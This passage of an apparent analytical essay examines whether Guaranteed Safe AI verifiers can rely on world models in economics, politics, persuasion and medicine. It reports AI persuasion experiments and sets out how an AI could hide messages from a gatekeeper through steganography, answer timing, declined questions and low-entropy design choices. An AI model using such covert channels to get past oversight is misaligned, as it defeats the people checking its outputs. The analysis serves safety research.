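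The proof covers only the step from one program to another. Lawyers still have to check whether the program agrees with the statute, and officials still have to find out whether the child lives at that address. The result is still valuable, because every household with the same facts gets the same amount, including households that nobody thought of when testing.

The cost of the benefit is harder to predict, because the law itself changes what people earn. In the example, a parent of one child loses 1,200 euros a year if their pay rises from 60,000 to 60,001 euros, so some parents will turn down overtime. An AI that estimated the cost from last year's incomes would get it wrong.

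### When the forecast is part of the cause

Robert Lucas made a general objection to economic forecasting in 1976. Economists measured how two quantities had moved together in the past and used the result to predict the effects of a new policy. Lucas argued that such relationships depend on what people expect, and that a new policy changes those expectations.

Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches people's expectations, and half a point lower for every point by which inflation exceeds them. For twenty years the central bank aims for 2% inflation and everyone expects 2%. The records then show a reliable trade-off, with 4.5% unemployment in years with 3% inflation and 5.5% in years with 1%. An AI planner that has learned this trade-off proposes 6% inflation to bring unemployment down to 3%. Within a few years people expect 6% and demand wages to match, so unemployment returns to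 5% while inflation stays at 6%. A verifier that used the old trade-off as its world model would have certified that the plan met the requirement "unemployment stays below 4%". Another twenty years of records under the same 2% target would only have made the trade-off look more reliable.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study the same problem in machine learning. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges her more interest, which makes default more likely. According to a 2023 survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, also titled *Performative Prediction*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani,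 and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast would still come true after publication if the outcome depended on the forecast continuously, without jumps.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their theory with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Their formula can also describe a bank that lends to two groups of new restaurants and sets its interest rates by its forecasts of default. Suppose that 60% of the first group and 40% of the second would default if the forecasts had no effect. Suppose also that each percentage point by which a forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.3 points to the real default rate, and each point below 50% subtracts 0.3.

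The bank starts by forecasting 60% for the first group, and 63% default. It retrains its model on the new data and forecasts 63%, and 63.9% default. After a few more rounds the forecast settles at 64.3%, which is then also the true rate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, because retraining it on the data it produces changes nothing. They prove that retraining always leads to a single stable model if

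ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far people's behaviour shifts when the model changes, β how quickly the slope of the forecasting error changes with the data, and γ how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the bank, the distance shrinks to 30% of its previous value each round.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that the standard results still need people's response to be small compared with the curvature of the error. Sometimes no stable forecast exists. Suppose drivers all avoid a bridge when an app puts the chance of a traffic jam at 50% or more, and otherwise all take it and cause a jam. An app that retrained after each day would alternate between 0% and 100% and be wrong every time. Simon's argument does not help here,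 because the drivers' response jumps at 50%. A bank run can involve a similar jump, if depositors all withdraw at once when their worry reaches a certain level.

Stability also does not guarantee a good result. The bank's stable forecast leaves 64.3% of the first group in default instead of 60%. The model with the smallest average error is worse for this group. It forecasts a default rate of 75% for them, and 67.5% then default. For the second group it forecasts 25%, and 32.5% default. These forecasts are exaggerated, but they push the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes it easier to predict whether each restaurant will default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish such *steering* from learning. Training an AI to forecast human behaviour, and scoring it only on accuracy, also rewards it for making people more predictable.

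A verifier needs limits on how people may respond to each possible output, not a stable forecast. If 0.3 is a reliable upper limit for the bank, even a forecast of 100% cannot push the first group's default rate above 75%, and a legal cap on interest rates would probably lower that further. But somebody has to measure the 0.3, and it has to stay the same. The basic theory in "Performative Prediction" (Perdomo et al.) assumes that the same model always produces the same response, but depositors who have lived through one bank run will react differently to the next rumour.

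### How far ahead anyone can see

If a disease's daily growth rate is between 5% and 10%, then 1,000 cases today become between 1,400 and 1,950 in a week, and between 4,300 and 17,400 in 30 days. People also stay at home when the numbers look bad, which changes the growth rate. Between 2020 and 2022, dozens of teams submitted weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths to a shared US repository, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Its organisers found that the error 20 weeks ahead was three to five times the error one week ahead.

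Individual lives are even harder to predict. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of a competition in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for some 4,000 families, such as a child's school grades at age 15 and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had thousands of facts about each family, collected since the child's birth. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship and about 5% for the other four outcomes, only slightly better than a simple model with four predictors. A sound world model must therefore allow almost any outcome for one family, but it can set much narrower bounds for all the families together, provided that nothing makes them act in concert.

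ForecastBench compares how well AI systems and people forecast current events, including politics, conflict and the economy. In October 2025, a group of "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, still led with an error score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best language model. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25. The gap was closing, and the organisers projected from the trend that language models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

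Even an AI that forecasts better than every superforecaster gives only probabilities, not limits on what can happen. If a gatekeeper approves a hundred unrelated plans because a perfectly calibrated AI gives each a 1% chance of disaster, about one of them can be expected to end in disaster.

Bouchaud argues in *To make sense of complex systems, send in the agents* that even qualitative predictions are hard in an economy of many different agents who affect one another. He suggests simulating such agents to identify possible scenarios instead. If a plan leads to a collapse in a simulation, that is a reason to examine it more closely for danger. But simulations cannot show that a plan is safe, because they may miss the scenario that matters.

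### Planning for the worst of several models

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a more cautious method, *robust control*, from engineering to economics. Their decision-maker starts with a baseline model that she suspects is wrong. She considers every model that is statistically close to it and chooses the policy that does best under the worst of them. The distance of an alternative model *q* from the baseline *p* is its relative entropy, so she considers every *q* with

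Σ *q* ln(*q* / *p*) ≤ η

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and η sets how suspicious she is. Suppose her baseline gives a 10% chance of recession in any year. With η = 0.044, the set includes every chance of recession up to 20%, so she prepares for 20%.

Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing η based on which models cannot be distinguished using the available data. With 25 years of records, even the best test mistakes a 10% chance for a 20% chance, or the reverse, nearly a quarter of the time, so a decision-maker would be rash to dismiss 20%.

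This is already a partial model of the kind that GS AI needs, since its users judge a policy by the worst member of a credal set. Economists have used it to study questions such as how central banks should set interest rates when they distrust their own models. But the set includes only models within a limited relative entropy of the baseline, so any event with zero probability in the baseline has zero probability in all of them. The method therefore protects against wrong probabilities, but not against outcomes missing from the baseline. If an economist's baseline leaves out bank runs, her worst case will contain none, however large she makes η.

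Ammann's 2026 programme thesis sets a more modest goal for macroeconomic and epidemic modelling, which it groups with climate and ecology. The goal is models that experts can audit and combine more easily, "not certified autonomy". Because causes in these fields are uncertain, she writes, the target of verification may have to move "from correctness to consistency".

A consistency check on an epidemic model could confirm that everyone who stops being healthy becomes infected, so that nobody vanishes from the population, or that two teams' models agree where they overlap. In a model of an economy, it could confirm that every loan is one party's debt and another's asset. An epidemic model with 5% daily growth and one with 10% would both pass. Such checks would help a health ministry find out why its dozen models disagree. A gatekeeper could not use them to decide whether reopening schools is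 safe, because consistent models can give opposite answers.

### Does the model have to contain politics?

The Open Agency Architecture could not leave out markets, economies and politics, because its AI would act on the whole world. In 2023, a reader commenting on Kolly and Segerie's explanation of the architecture asked whether the simulation would have to include human behaviour, economics and politics. The reader expected that it would, and feared that simulating hundreds of millions of intelligent agents would take too much computation to be practical.

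Kolly replied with what he called a "very simplified, probably wrong" version of Dalrymple's view, in which the AI only has to avoid hurting people directly, for instance with weapons, by removing oxygen or by increasing radiation. It runs for a limited time, after which it should no longer affect the world, and the stakeholders can look at the results and train another AI if they are unhappy. On this view, chemistry and physics need a fine model, a coarser one is enough for economics and politics, and nobody should simulate millions of people. Kolly said he would remain sceptical until he saw the mathematical model of human boundaries or a very convincing prototype.

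The physical half of this reply is strong, since a rule against releasing a poison can be checked without a theory of elections. Physical harms that result from other people's decisions are harder to rule out. Suppose the rule is that nobody dies in a war, and the coarse model allows governments to do anything. War is then possible after every plan, including doing nothing, so the verifier has to reject them all. Mobileye's engineers had the same difficulty with "never be in a crash", so they required only that the car never cause one. The equivalent here would be that the AI never itself fires a weapon or poisons anyone. A coarse model can support that rule, but the rule permits an AI to set off a bank run or bring down a government, even if people later die as a result.

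The time limit gives only partial protection, because an AI's effects can outlast its run. A policy that runs for a week can sign a thirty-year loan, start a rumour or help to pass a law. Stakeholders who dislike the result can decline to renew the policy, but that does not cancel the loan. Deciding which results count as bad after a week also requires some idea of their later effects.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could model societies, markets or ecosystems with reasonable fidelity over long periods. The commenter added that, unlike in physics, an accurate model of a civilisation where the AI is at work has to include the AI and its model, and so on without end. The commenter also expected political bargaining to matter more than finding a workable plan, since a powerful civilisation could carry out many plans if everybody agreed on one. People or language models could then propose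 fairly short-term plans and bargain over them, without an AI trained in a simulated world. The commenter still thought that writing down wishes, constraints and bargaining rules formally would be a great step forward, and that all of it would rest on some world model.

These positions are closer than they look, since both prefer short plans and neither asks for a faithful simulation of society. They differ over whether a crude social model is good enough, which depends on the specification. A crude model is enough for a list of physical prohibitions, but it is either unsound or useless for guaranteeing that a plan will leave a country stable in ten years. A third commenter, with years of experience in quantum chemistry simulations, thought that the physical model was nowhere near complete enough and that the social one was more urgent, because language models were already expert talkers.

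The Gaia Network, a design from December 2023, replaces the single world model with many local ones. Each makes predictions about one target, such as a farm, and exchanges results with neighbouring models. When several models cover the same target, users choose whichever predicts best. Its designers, who had built a prototype for farming and land use, argued that formal guarantees based on oversimplified models create false certainty. They expected errors to be corrected faster in small models tested against real outcomes every day than in one enormous model.

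Daily correction works well for a farm, where a bad forecast ruins part of a harvest and the next season brings new data. It does little for a financial crisis that comes once in a generation. Local models can also fail when many institutions act on them at once, even if each model is correct on its own. Suppose ten banks each plan to sell a billion euros' worth of bonds in an emergency, and each has a model that correctly shows the market can absorb its sale. If all ten sell at once in a crisis, the price falls and none of them raises the money it planned on. Foreseeing this requires a model of the whole market, even a crude one, that allows for everybody selling on the same day.

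### Which political harms have a definition?

Some harms in politics are breaches of procedure, and a verifier can check procedures much as it checks an exchange. Others are changes in society itself. All the checks in this table except the last could refer to records and permissions that a computer system already contains.

| Harm | What a verifier could check | What would still pass |
|---|---|---|
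| Miscounted votes | Every valid ballot counts exactly once | Officials who keep eligible voters off the roll |
| Unlawful surveillance | No access to private records without a judge's signature | Judges who sign everything |
| Bought elections | Campaign spending stays under a limit | Help that costs nothing |
| Seizure of power | Military systems obey only orders that several separate offices have approved | One person who controls all the offices |
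| Manipulated voters | Nothing, without a model of how people change their minds | |

The checks are worth having because a coup is harder if every office has to take part, and a machine that rejects orders without the right signatures cannot be bribed. But elected governments have often become undemocratic in the ways listed in the right-hand column, with every signature in place. To rule these out, a specification would need terms such as "independent judge". An official's independence depends on whether she would decide the same way if the government wanted the opposite outcome, which a record of past signatures cannot show.

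Markets have a similar problem with *spoofing*, in which a trader places orders she intends to cancel so that others will think demand is high. US law defines the offence by the intention to cancel. An order book shows only the cancellations, and honest traders also cancel most of their orders as prices change. A limit on cancellations would be easy to check, but it would punish many honest traders and miss a spoofer who stayed just under it. For an AI trader, a checker would have to find the intention in the network's internal workings or in the plan it submitted. A gatekeeper that sees the plan before it takes effect could at least examine it.

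Someone also has to choose the specification. Ammann's thesis treats this as an open problem because a specification reflects choices about which risks are acceptable and whose preferences count, and she wants methods that let different groups deliberate over those choices. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also applies when a committee votes on three or more draft specifications, any of which could win. Every voting rule that is neither a dictatorship nor a lottery will then sometimes reward a member for misstating her preferences. The committee may still reach a sensible decision, but the verifier cannot certify that it did.

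The table has no checkable rule for voter manipulation because the harm lies in how a message influences the person who hears it. A campaign that tells the truth about a candidate's record may move the same number of votes as one that frightens people with a lie, through the same screens and at the same cost. Limits on spending or on the number of messages would therefore apply equally to both.

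## Persuasion and conversation

Unlike a running tap, a chatbot's reply has no effect until somebody reads it. Conversation is the domain where critics of GS AI are most confident in their objections and where its proponents concede the most.

### Minds, readers and definitions

Dickson does not expect any chatbot to come with a proof that it never misinforms. He argues first that the effect of a reply depends on what the user does with it. A user may ignore it, post it on social media, work it into a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the developer cannot say whose minds the world model should contain. He also argues that nobody can model those minds. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of one human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Finally, misinformation has no agreed definition, since a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out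 of context. If Dickson is right on all three, the developer has neither a world model nor a safety specification.

A safety guarantee doesn't require a model of people's brains. The ACAS X proof, for example, needed only limits on what a pilot might do. Dalrymple and colleagues want to list people's possible behaviours instead of predicting them, and point out that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an AI with general abilities.

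The list of a pilot's possible actions is short because the aircraft limits what any pilot can do. Someone reading a chatbot's reply may believe it or laugh at it, and may then change her vote, leave her husband or stop taking her heart medicine. Any list that is sure to contain her real response also contains harmful ones, whatever the reply says. A verifier would therefore have to reject every reply, even "good morning", which makes the bound vacuous. Dickson's conclusion still holds, though for a different reason. The modeller lacks an outer limit on how people respond to words, and even a complete brain map might not supply one.

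Ammann excludes chatbots from her proposal because natural language is so open a domain that formally specifying safety seems intractable, as she explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A critic who commented on the post found this frustrating. He complained that advocates leave language out when they argue that GS AI is feasible, but argue that it is important because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees.

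Her plan contains a partial answer. She expects some AI systems to become able to model and exploit human psychology, and would then stop people from dealing with them directly. The AI would work in a sealed environment and hand over checked solutions to well-defined problems. This could make the system safer to use, but people could no longer chat with it.

### How true statements mislead

One could define misinforming someone as making them less confident of something true. A program could check for this if it had an accurate model of how that person thinks.

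Suppose researchers have run 20 trials of a drug that does not work, and six found a benefit by chance. A trial finds a benefit 80% of the time if a drug works and 30% of the time if it doesn't. A chatbot truthfully describes the six favourable trials to two readers, Clara and Tom, who both start out thinking the drug has a 50% chance of working.

The chatbot's true statements mislead Clara because she assumes that these six trials are the only ones. Each one multiplies her odds by 0.8/0.3, and she ends up 99.7% sure that the drug works. The same statements inform Tom because he knows that there were 20 trials and that this chatbot always mentions every favourable one. He infers that the other 14 found nothing, and each of those multiplies his odds by 0.2/0.7. He puts the chance that the drug works below one in 100,000.

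Drug trials allow a better rule. If a public register lists every trial, a gatekeeper can require the chatbot to report all of them, which prevents it from misleading Clara by reporting only some. But nobody keeps a register of the facts that matter to someone deciding whether to change jobs, and a reply listing them all would be too long to read.

### What the persuasion experiments found

Researchers have measured how much AI systems can change people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about a non-political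 topic.

| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

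The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

A gatekeeper could enforce such a cap today by counting words and seconds, without modelling the reader. The cap would be a checkable specification, and it would have removed the AI's advantage over skilled people. The AI would still have been influential, since the debaters it matched under the cap moved opinions by nearly ten points.

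The evidence suggests that requiring the AI to be accurate would do little to limit persuasion. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up, and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues, had found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to pack its replies with information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling another model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, so inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of saying a great deal than the source of the persuasion.

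An accuracy rule would still be useful. In the 2025 experiments, an AI fact-checker's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professionals, so a gatekeeper could apply the rule approximately, though not provably. The rule would protect people from false claims but leave them exposed to many well-chosen true ones, as Clara was.

Elections show the same pattern. Hause Lin and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in December 2025 in which chatbots argued for one candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Chatbots moved voters in three countries. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, in Science News, reported that they were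 as persuasive when wrong as when right. Nature Asia (2025) quotes two commentators who worry that such inaccuracies spread unevenly "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

These shifts fade over time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The 2026 team contacted its participants again after five to ten months. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. These results are reassuring about a single conversation, but less so about an assistant that someone consults every day or a conversation just before a vote.

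Opinions are also only a proxy for behaviour. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Conversations with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and conversations with professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour. But effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, so a specification that limited changes in opinion would not necessarily limit changes in behaviour.

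### From the average to one person

A modeller could not use 13.9 points as the missing outer limit, because it is an average. An average shift of 14 points arises if everybody moves by 14, if one person in five moves by 70 and the rest don't move, or if half move by 64 in the intended direction and half by 36 in the other. The experiments show that the effect varies. The AI's lead over human persuaders, for instance, was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly hostile to a policy and 3.7 among those who were fairly friendly. A guarantee for each user needs the largest effect on anyone, which the experiments do not show.

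Averages give a useful guarantee when only the total matters, as with electricity demand and, partly, elections. If a campaign has separate conversations with 100,000 voters, the average effect predicts the number of converts reasonably well, as long as the voters resemble the study participants and don't influence one another. But Dickson's point about messages being passed on applies here, because one reader may repeat the chatbot's argument to thousands.

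Even very large experiments can miss rare but serious harms. If one reader in 100,000 stopped taking vital medicine because of something a chatbot wrote, an experiment with 6,923 people would have a 93% chance of including no such reader. By the calculation used for the medicine store's spike-free days, finding none would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 2,300. Among 100 million users, a rate just below that limit would still mean about 43,000 cases.

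The conditions also differ from ordinary life in ways that could push the effect up or down. Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Hackenburg's were volunteers in online surveys, talking to strangers. Both studies tested arguments for policies and candidates, not attempts to find the sentence that would most harm a particular lonely person. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average in the 2025 experiments, but that average could hide larger effects on some people.

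### Penalising changes in what people want

Another approach is to define manipulation as a change in the person and set a limit on it. In 2022 Micah Carroll and colleagues worked out a version for recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or articles a user sees next. Such a system can learn to shift people's tastes towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. Their remedy compares the user's predicted preferences with those she would have developed in some acceptable way, for example without the system's interference, and penalises the difference. As a specification, this becomes

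distance(preferences with the system, preferences without it) ≤ δ

Suppose a woman spends 10% of her viewing time on conspiracy videos, and her friends' enthusiasm would raise this to 15% within a year. If a recommender would raise it to 40% instead, the distance between the two outcomes is 25 points. With δ at 10 points, the verifier rejects that recommender and accepts one that would raise it to 20%.

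The rule avoids blaming the system for what her friends do, but it requires predicting both figures. Carroll and colleagues trained a model of users on records of past behaviour and tested the method in simulations. The model may be wrong about a recommender unlike any in the records, just as a driving simulator may be wrong about a new driving program. "Without the system" is also hard to define for someone who has relied on it for ten years, because taking it away would itself affect them.

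The worst difficulty is that many good influences change what people want. A language course that gives a student a lasting love of French films shifts her preferences at least as much as a propaganda campaign might. A δ small enough to exclude the propaganda also excludes the course. A specification could make an exception for changes she would approve of, but it would then have to use her judgment from either before or after the change, and people who join cults often approve afterwards.

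Carroll and colleagues (2023) identified four notions on which a definition of manipulation may depend: the system's incentives, its intent, how covert the influence is, and whether it does harm. Covertness is the easiest to check, since a gatekeeper can require a notice that the AI is trying to persuade the reader, but Lin's participants had that information and still changed their minds.

Dalrymple and colleagues mention rules requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. In one design, a machine sometimes seals an answer before anyone reads it and later compares it with the facts. The AI earns its reward only for these sealed answers, so it gains nothing by flattering or frightening the reader.

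This design works only for questions whose answers somebody can check later, such as how much rain will fall tomorrow. It removes the motive to influence readers, but the forecasts can still influence them. A sincere and accurate forecast that a bank will fail may still start a run when people do read it. The design also controls only what training rewards, and the trained network may have learned other aims.

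### Counting bits instead of modelling minds

Ammann's substitute does not model the reader's mind. She proposes it as a defence against *steganography*, the hiding of messages inside something innocent. An AI that designs delivery routes might have 1,024 acceptable routes, and its choice of route can send ten bits of information to anyone who knows the code. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so ten bits distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities.

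She proposes that the AI prove two things about its solution, that it is correct and that it is the only correct one. If φ is the specification and *x* the solution, the gatekeeper demands proofs of

φ(*x*), and for every *y*: if φ(*y*) then *y* = *x*

The AI can then hand over *x* or decline to answer. Since the question alone determines *x*, the AI contributes at most one bit. The gatekeeper's program should check the proofs and then delete them, because a long proof can be written in many ways and so could also carry a message.

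How much harm could an AI do with a few such bits? Suppose people will ask *n* questions, each with two possible responses, and imagine first that a coin chooses every response. Let *p* be the probability that harm follows. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of responses, and the coin produces each with probability 1/2ⁿ. If *h*(*s*) is the probability of harm after the sequence *s*, then

*p* = (1/2ⁿ) × (the sum of *h*(*s*) over all sequences)

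No term in the sum is negative, so each *h*(*s*) is at most the whole sum, 2ⁿ*p*. An adversary who knows and chooses the worst sequence therefore causes harm with probability at most 2ⁿ*p*. The limit holds even if the AI adapts to people's reactions, because it can make any course of events at most 2ⁿ times as likely as the coin would.

With *p* at one in a billion, the limit grows like this:

| One-bit answers | Probability of harm is at most |
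|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in a billion |
| 10 | about 1 in a million |
| 20 | 0.1% |
| 25 | 3.4% |
| 29 | 54% |
| 30 | no guarantee |

This is a strong result for a domain with no usable model of people. It applies to both gullible and suspicious readers and doesn't require a definition of manipulation. Like the theorem about Anna's bid, it holds whatever the opponent does.

It also shows why the method cannot work for chatbots. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English text carries roughly one bit per letter. At that rate, a reply of 294 words, the AI's average in the 2026 experiments, contains well over a thousand bits, and even the capped replies of about 55 words contain around 300. If *p* is one in a billion, the guarantee becomes useless after 30 bits, or about five words.

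The lack of a guarantee does not show that conversation is dangerous. The calculation assumes an adversary who knows exactly which words will cause harm, whereas people take in thousands of bits from salesmen and relatives every day, usually without serious harm.

### Is the limit a model of psychology?

One reader of Ammann's post asked her to sketch how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another replied that her proposal already contains one, in which people are safe from any manipulative message shorter than some number of bits, *N*. On this view, persuasion takes time, and no single word can take control of a mind at once.

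The reply has the right form, since it sets an outer limit without describing how minds work. The derivation above also shows where *N* would come from. The risk 2ⁿ*p* stays within δ, the highest acceptable probability of harm, as long as

*n* ≤ log₂(δ/*p*)

With δ at 0.1% and *p* at one in a billion, this allows 19 answers, and a 20th answer takes the risk just over the limit.

The bound is useful only if *p*, the probability of harm when a coin replaces the AI, can be shown to be very small. A company can test this by running the system with a coin, but confirming with 95% confidence that *p* is below one in a billion would take about three billion harmless runs. *p* also depends on the questions. If the staff of a chemical plant ask whether a valve is safe to open and act on the answer, a coin will be wrong about half the time, and *p* will be far too large for the bound to help. Ammann's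 version is safer because the AI can never give a wrong answer to a well-specified question, so the coin would only decide between the right answer and silence. Silence can still be harmful if, for example, a hospital is waiting for the answer.

The commenter acknowledged that nobody has good values for *N*. A thousand hostile bits within a minute are probably more dangerous than the same thousand spread over a year, so different periods would need different limits. The commenter suggested using the first few bits to find out how many more are safe. This is circular unless the answer comes with a proof, because a manipulative AI would recommend a higher limit.

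The bit count must also include everything that bears on the harm. For harm to one user, it is enough to count what reaches her. For the outcome of an election, unless one could show that copies of the AI cannot coordinate, one would have to add up the answers that all copies give to all voters, so a one-bit answer to each of a million voters would count as a million bits.

### Leaks, bad questions and unique answers

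An AI that may only answer yes or no can still send information by choosing when to answer. If it can delay its reply by any whole number of seconds from 1 to 1,024, each answer can carry ten extra bits, so 20 answers can carry 220 bits instead of 20. The commenter who proposed *N* also worried about leaks through energy use, and about engineers who study the network's internal workings and might read messages there that never passed the gatekeeper. Some of these leaks are easy to close. For example, a machine can release every answer at noon and treat any answer that isn't ready as a refusal. The general problem is harder, because if nobody notices a channel, the bit count will be wrong even when every calculation in the proof is correct.

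An AI whose answers are all provably correct can still mislead by choosing which questions to decline, so the wording of the question matters as much as the proof. If Clara asks separately about each of the 20 drug trials, the AI can answer for the six that found a benefit and decline for the other 14. She can prevent this by asking for all 20 results as one answer, so that the AI must give either the full list or nothing.

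A unique solution can still be unsafe to use. There may be only one cheapest rota that keeps every hospital ward staffed, and it may be cheapest because the nurses work double shifts. A question about how to make a chemical may have one correct answer, and the chemical may be a poison. In both cases the harm comes from the specification rather than a hidden message from the AI, so the information limit does not prevent it. The commenter noted that drugs and diseases also change people's minds, so the physical effects of a solution need a separate check.

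Few tasks naturally have only one correct answer. Arithmetic problems do, and so do questions such as which entries in a database meet a condition. Designers can sometimes create a single correct answer with a tie-breaking rule, such as asking for the shortest delivery route and, if several are equally short, the first in alphabetical order. The AI must then prove that no other route is shorter. Specialised algorithms can do that for a van with 20 stops, even though there are more than two quintillion orders in which to visit them. This approach mostly fails for computer programs, because no general method can prove that a program is the shortest one that does its job. The reader who asked about human psychology also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would be left.

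Where requiring a unique answer is too strict, Ammann suggests limiting the *entropy* of the AI's choice, which measures how unpredictable the choice is on average. But as with the persuasion experiments, an average can hide the case that matters. An AI with about a million acceptable designs might submit the standard one 99.9% of the time and otherwise pick any of the million. The entropy of that choice is only about 0.03 bits, but once in a thousand times the AI sends a 20-bit message.

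Limiting the number of designs that can reach people is safer than limiting the entropy. A gatekeeper can do some of this mechanically by rounding every dimension to the nearest millimetre, deleting comments from code and renaming its variables in a fixed order, so that thousands of variants become one. But lessons, negotiations and letters of condolence consist mainly of the choice of words, so removing that choice would leave little of them.

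## Biology and open-ended science

Blood sugar control is much easier to model than a conversation. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject it. Too little insulin lets glucose climb, which damages the body over time, and too much can make it fall so low that the person passes out. In an *artificial pancreas*, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, a program calculates the insulin dose, and a pump delivers it.

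### 300 virtual patients

In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer simulator of type 1 diabetes, built by researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for animal trials of insulin-dosing programs. In April the FDA let them test a program on people based solely on simulated tests. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the simulator and calls the decision a precedent.

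Each virtual patient is a set of values for 26 parameters in equations that track glucose and insulin through a few compartments, such as the stomach, gut, liver and blood. The simulator includes 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, whose parameters vary as widely as those of real patients. Most earlier simulators predicted only the population average, but a dose that suits the average patient can be dangerous for one who reacts strongly to insulin. The simulator also models the errors of three commercial sensors. For one of them, the simulated errors did not differ significantly from those of 56 real sensors on 28 patients.

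Simulations can test pump failures that nobody would try on a person. In one test, an insulin pump jams at top speed and empties its 300-unit reservoir in two hours, although the average virtual adult needs only 47 units a day. In a patient who is very sensitive to insulin, glucose falls from 110 milligrams per decilitre to 70, the bottom of the target range, in 37.5 minutes. In a patient with low sensitivity, the same fall takes more than two hours. Engineers can use these times to work out how soon an alarm has to sound. For the sensitive patient, it has to sound well before 37.5 minutes, because insulin already under the skin keeps entering the blood after the pump stops.

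This domain was manageable for several reasons. The specification concerns only glucose, which should stay between 70 and 180 and must especially avoid levels below 50 or above 300. A program can check a glucose curve against these limits without a definition of harm. The disturbances are also limited, since a meal contains only so much carbohydrate and a pump has a maximum speed. Clinical trials had already produced a great deal of data on how real patients respond.

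Even so, a simulator run is a test, not a proof. If a controller keeps all 300 virtual patients safe, the calculation used for the medicine store's spike-free days gives 95% confidence that the controller would fail fewer than about 1% of patients drawn in the same way. This result doesn't cover patients the simulator cannot produce. Kovatchev and colleagues warn that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in the body, and they treat simulation as a step before clinical trials, never a replacement for them.

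The warning was justified, because the 2008 version underestimated low blood sugar, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (Resalat et al., 2019). It was therefore unsound as a world model, and its error was in the dangerous direction. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto et al., 2014) describes the improved version submitted to the FDA in 2013. This version changes how insulin acts once glucose is low and adds glucagon, a hormone the body uses to raise glucose.

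*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (2026) points out that the revised simulator still produced the same glucose curve for the same meal at breakfast, lunch and dinner, although real patients' response to insulin changes over the day. Kovatchev and colleagues knew about this variation in 2009 but left it out because nobody had measured it well enough. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues added it in *UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (2018), and said that this extended the simulator's "domain of validity" from one meal to one day. The addition took ten years, even though glucose regulation is one of the most closely measured processes in medicine. Exercise, which also lowers glucose, was still missing when *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* appeared in 2022.

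Models of other organs are at very different stages. In *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, Balmus, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed simulated trials for the heart, lungs, kidneys, liver and pancreas. They consider work on the heart and liver comparatively established, while lung models have had much less attention. A compartment model like the one for diabetes runs in seconds or minutes, but a detailed three-dimensional organ model can take hours on a supercomputer. They know of no simulated trial that used a full "digital twin", a model of one patient that is updated with new measurements and guides treatment. The simulations also leave out patients who forget a dose, take the wrong amount or combine the medicine with other drugs, all of whom a guarantee about a medicine in use would have to cover.

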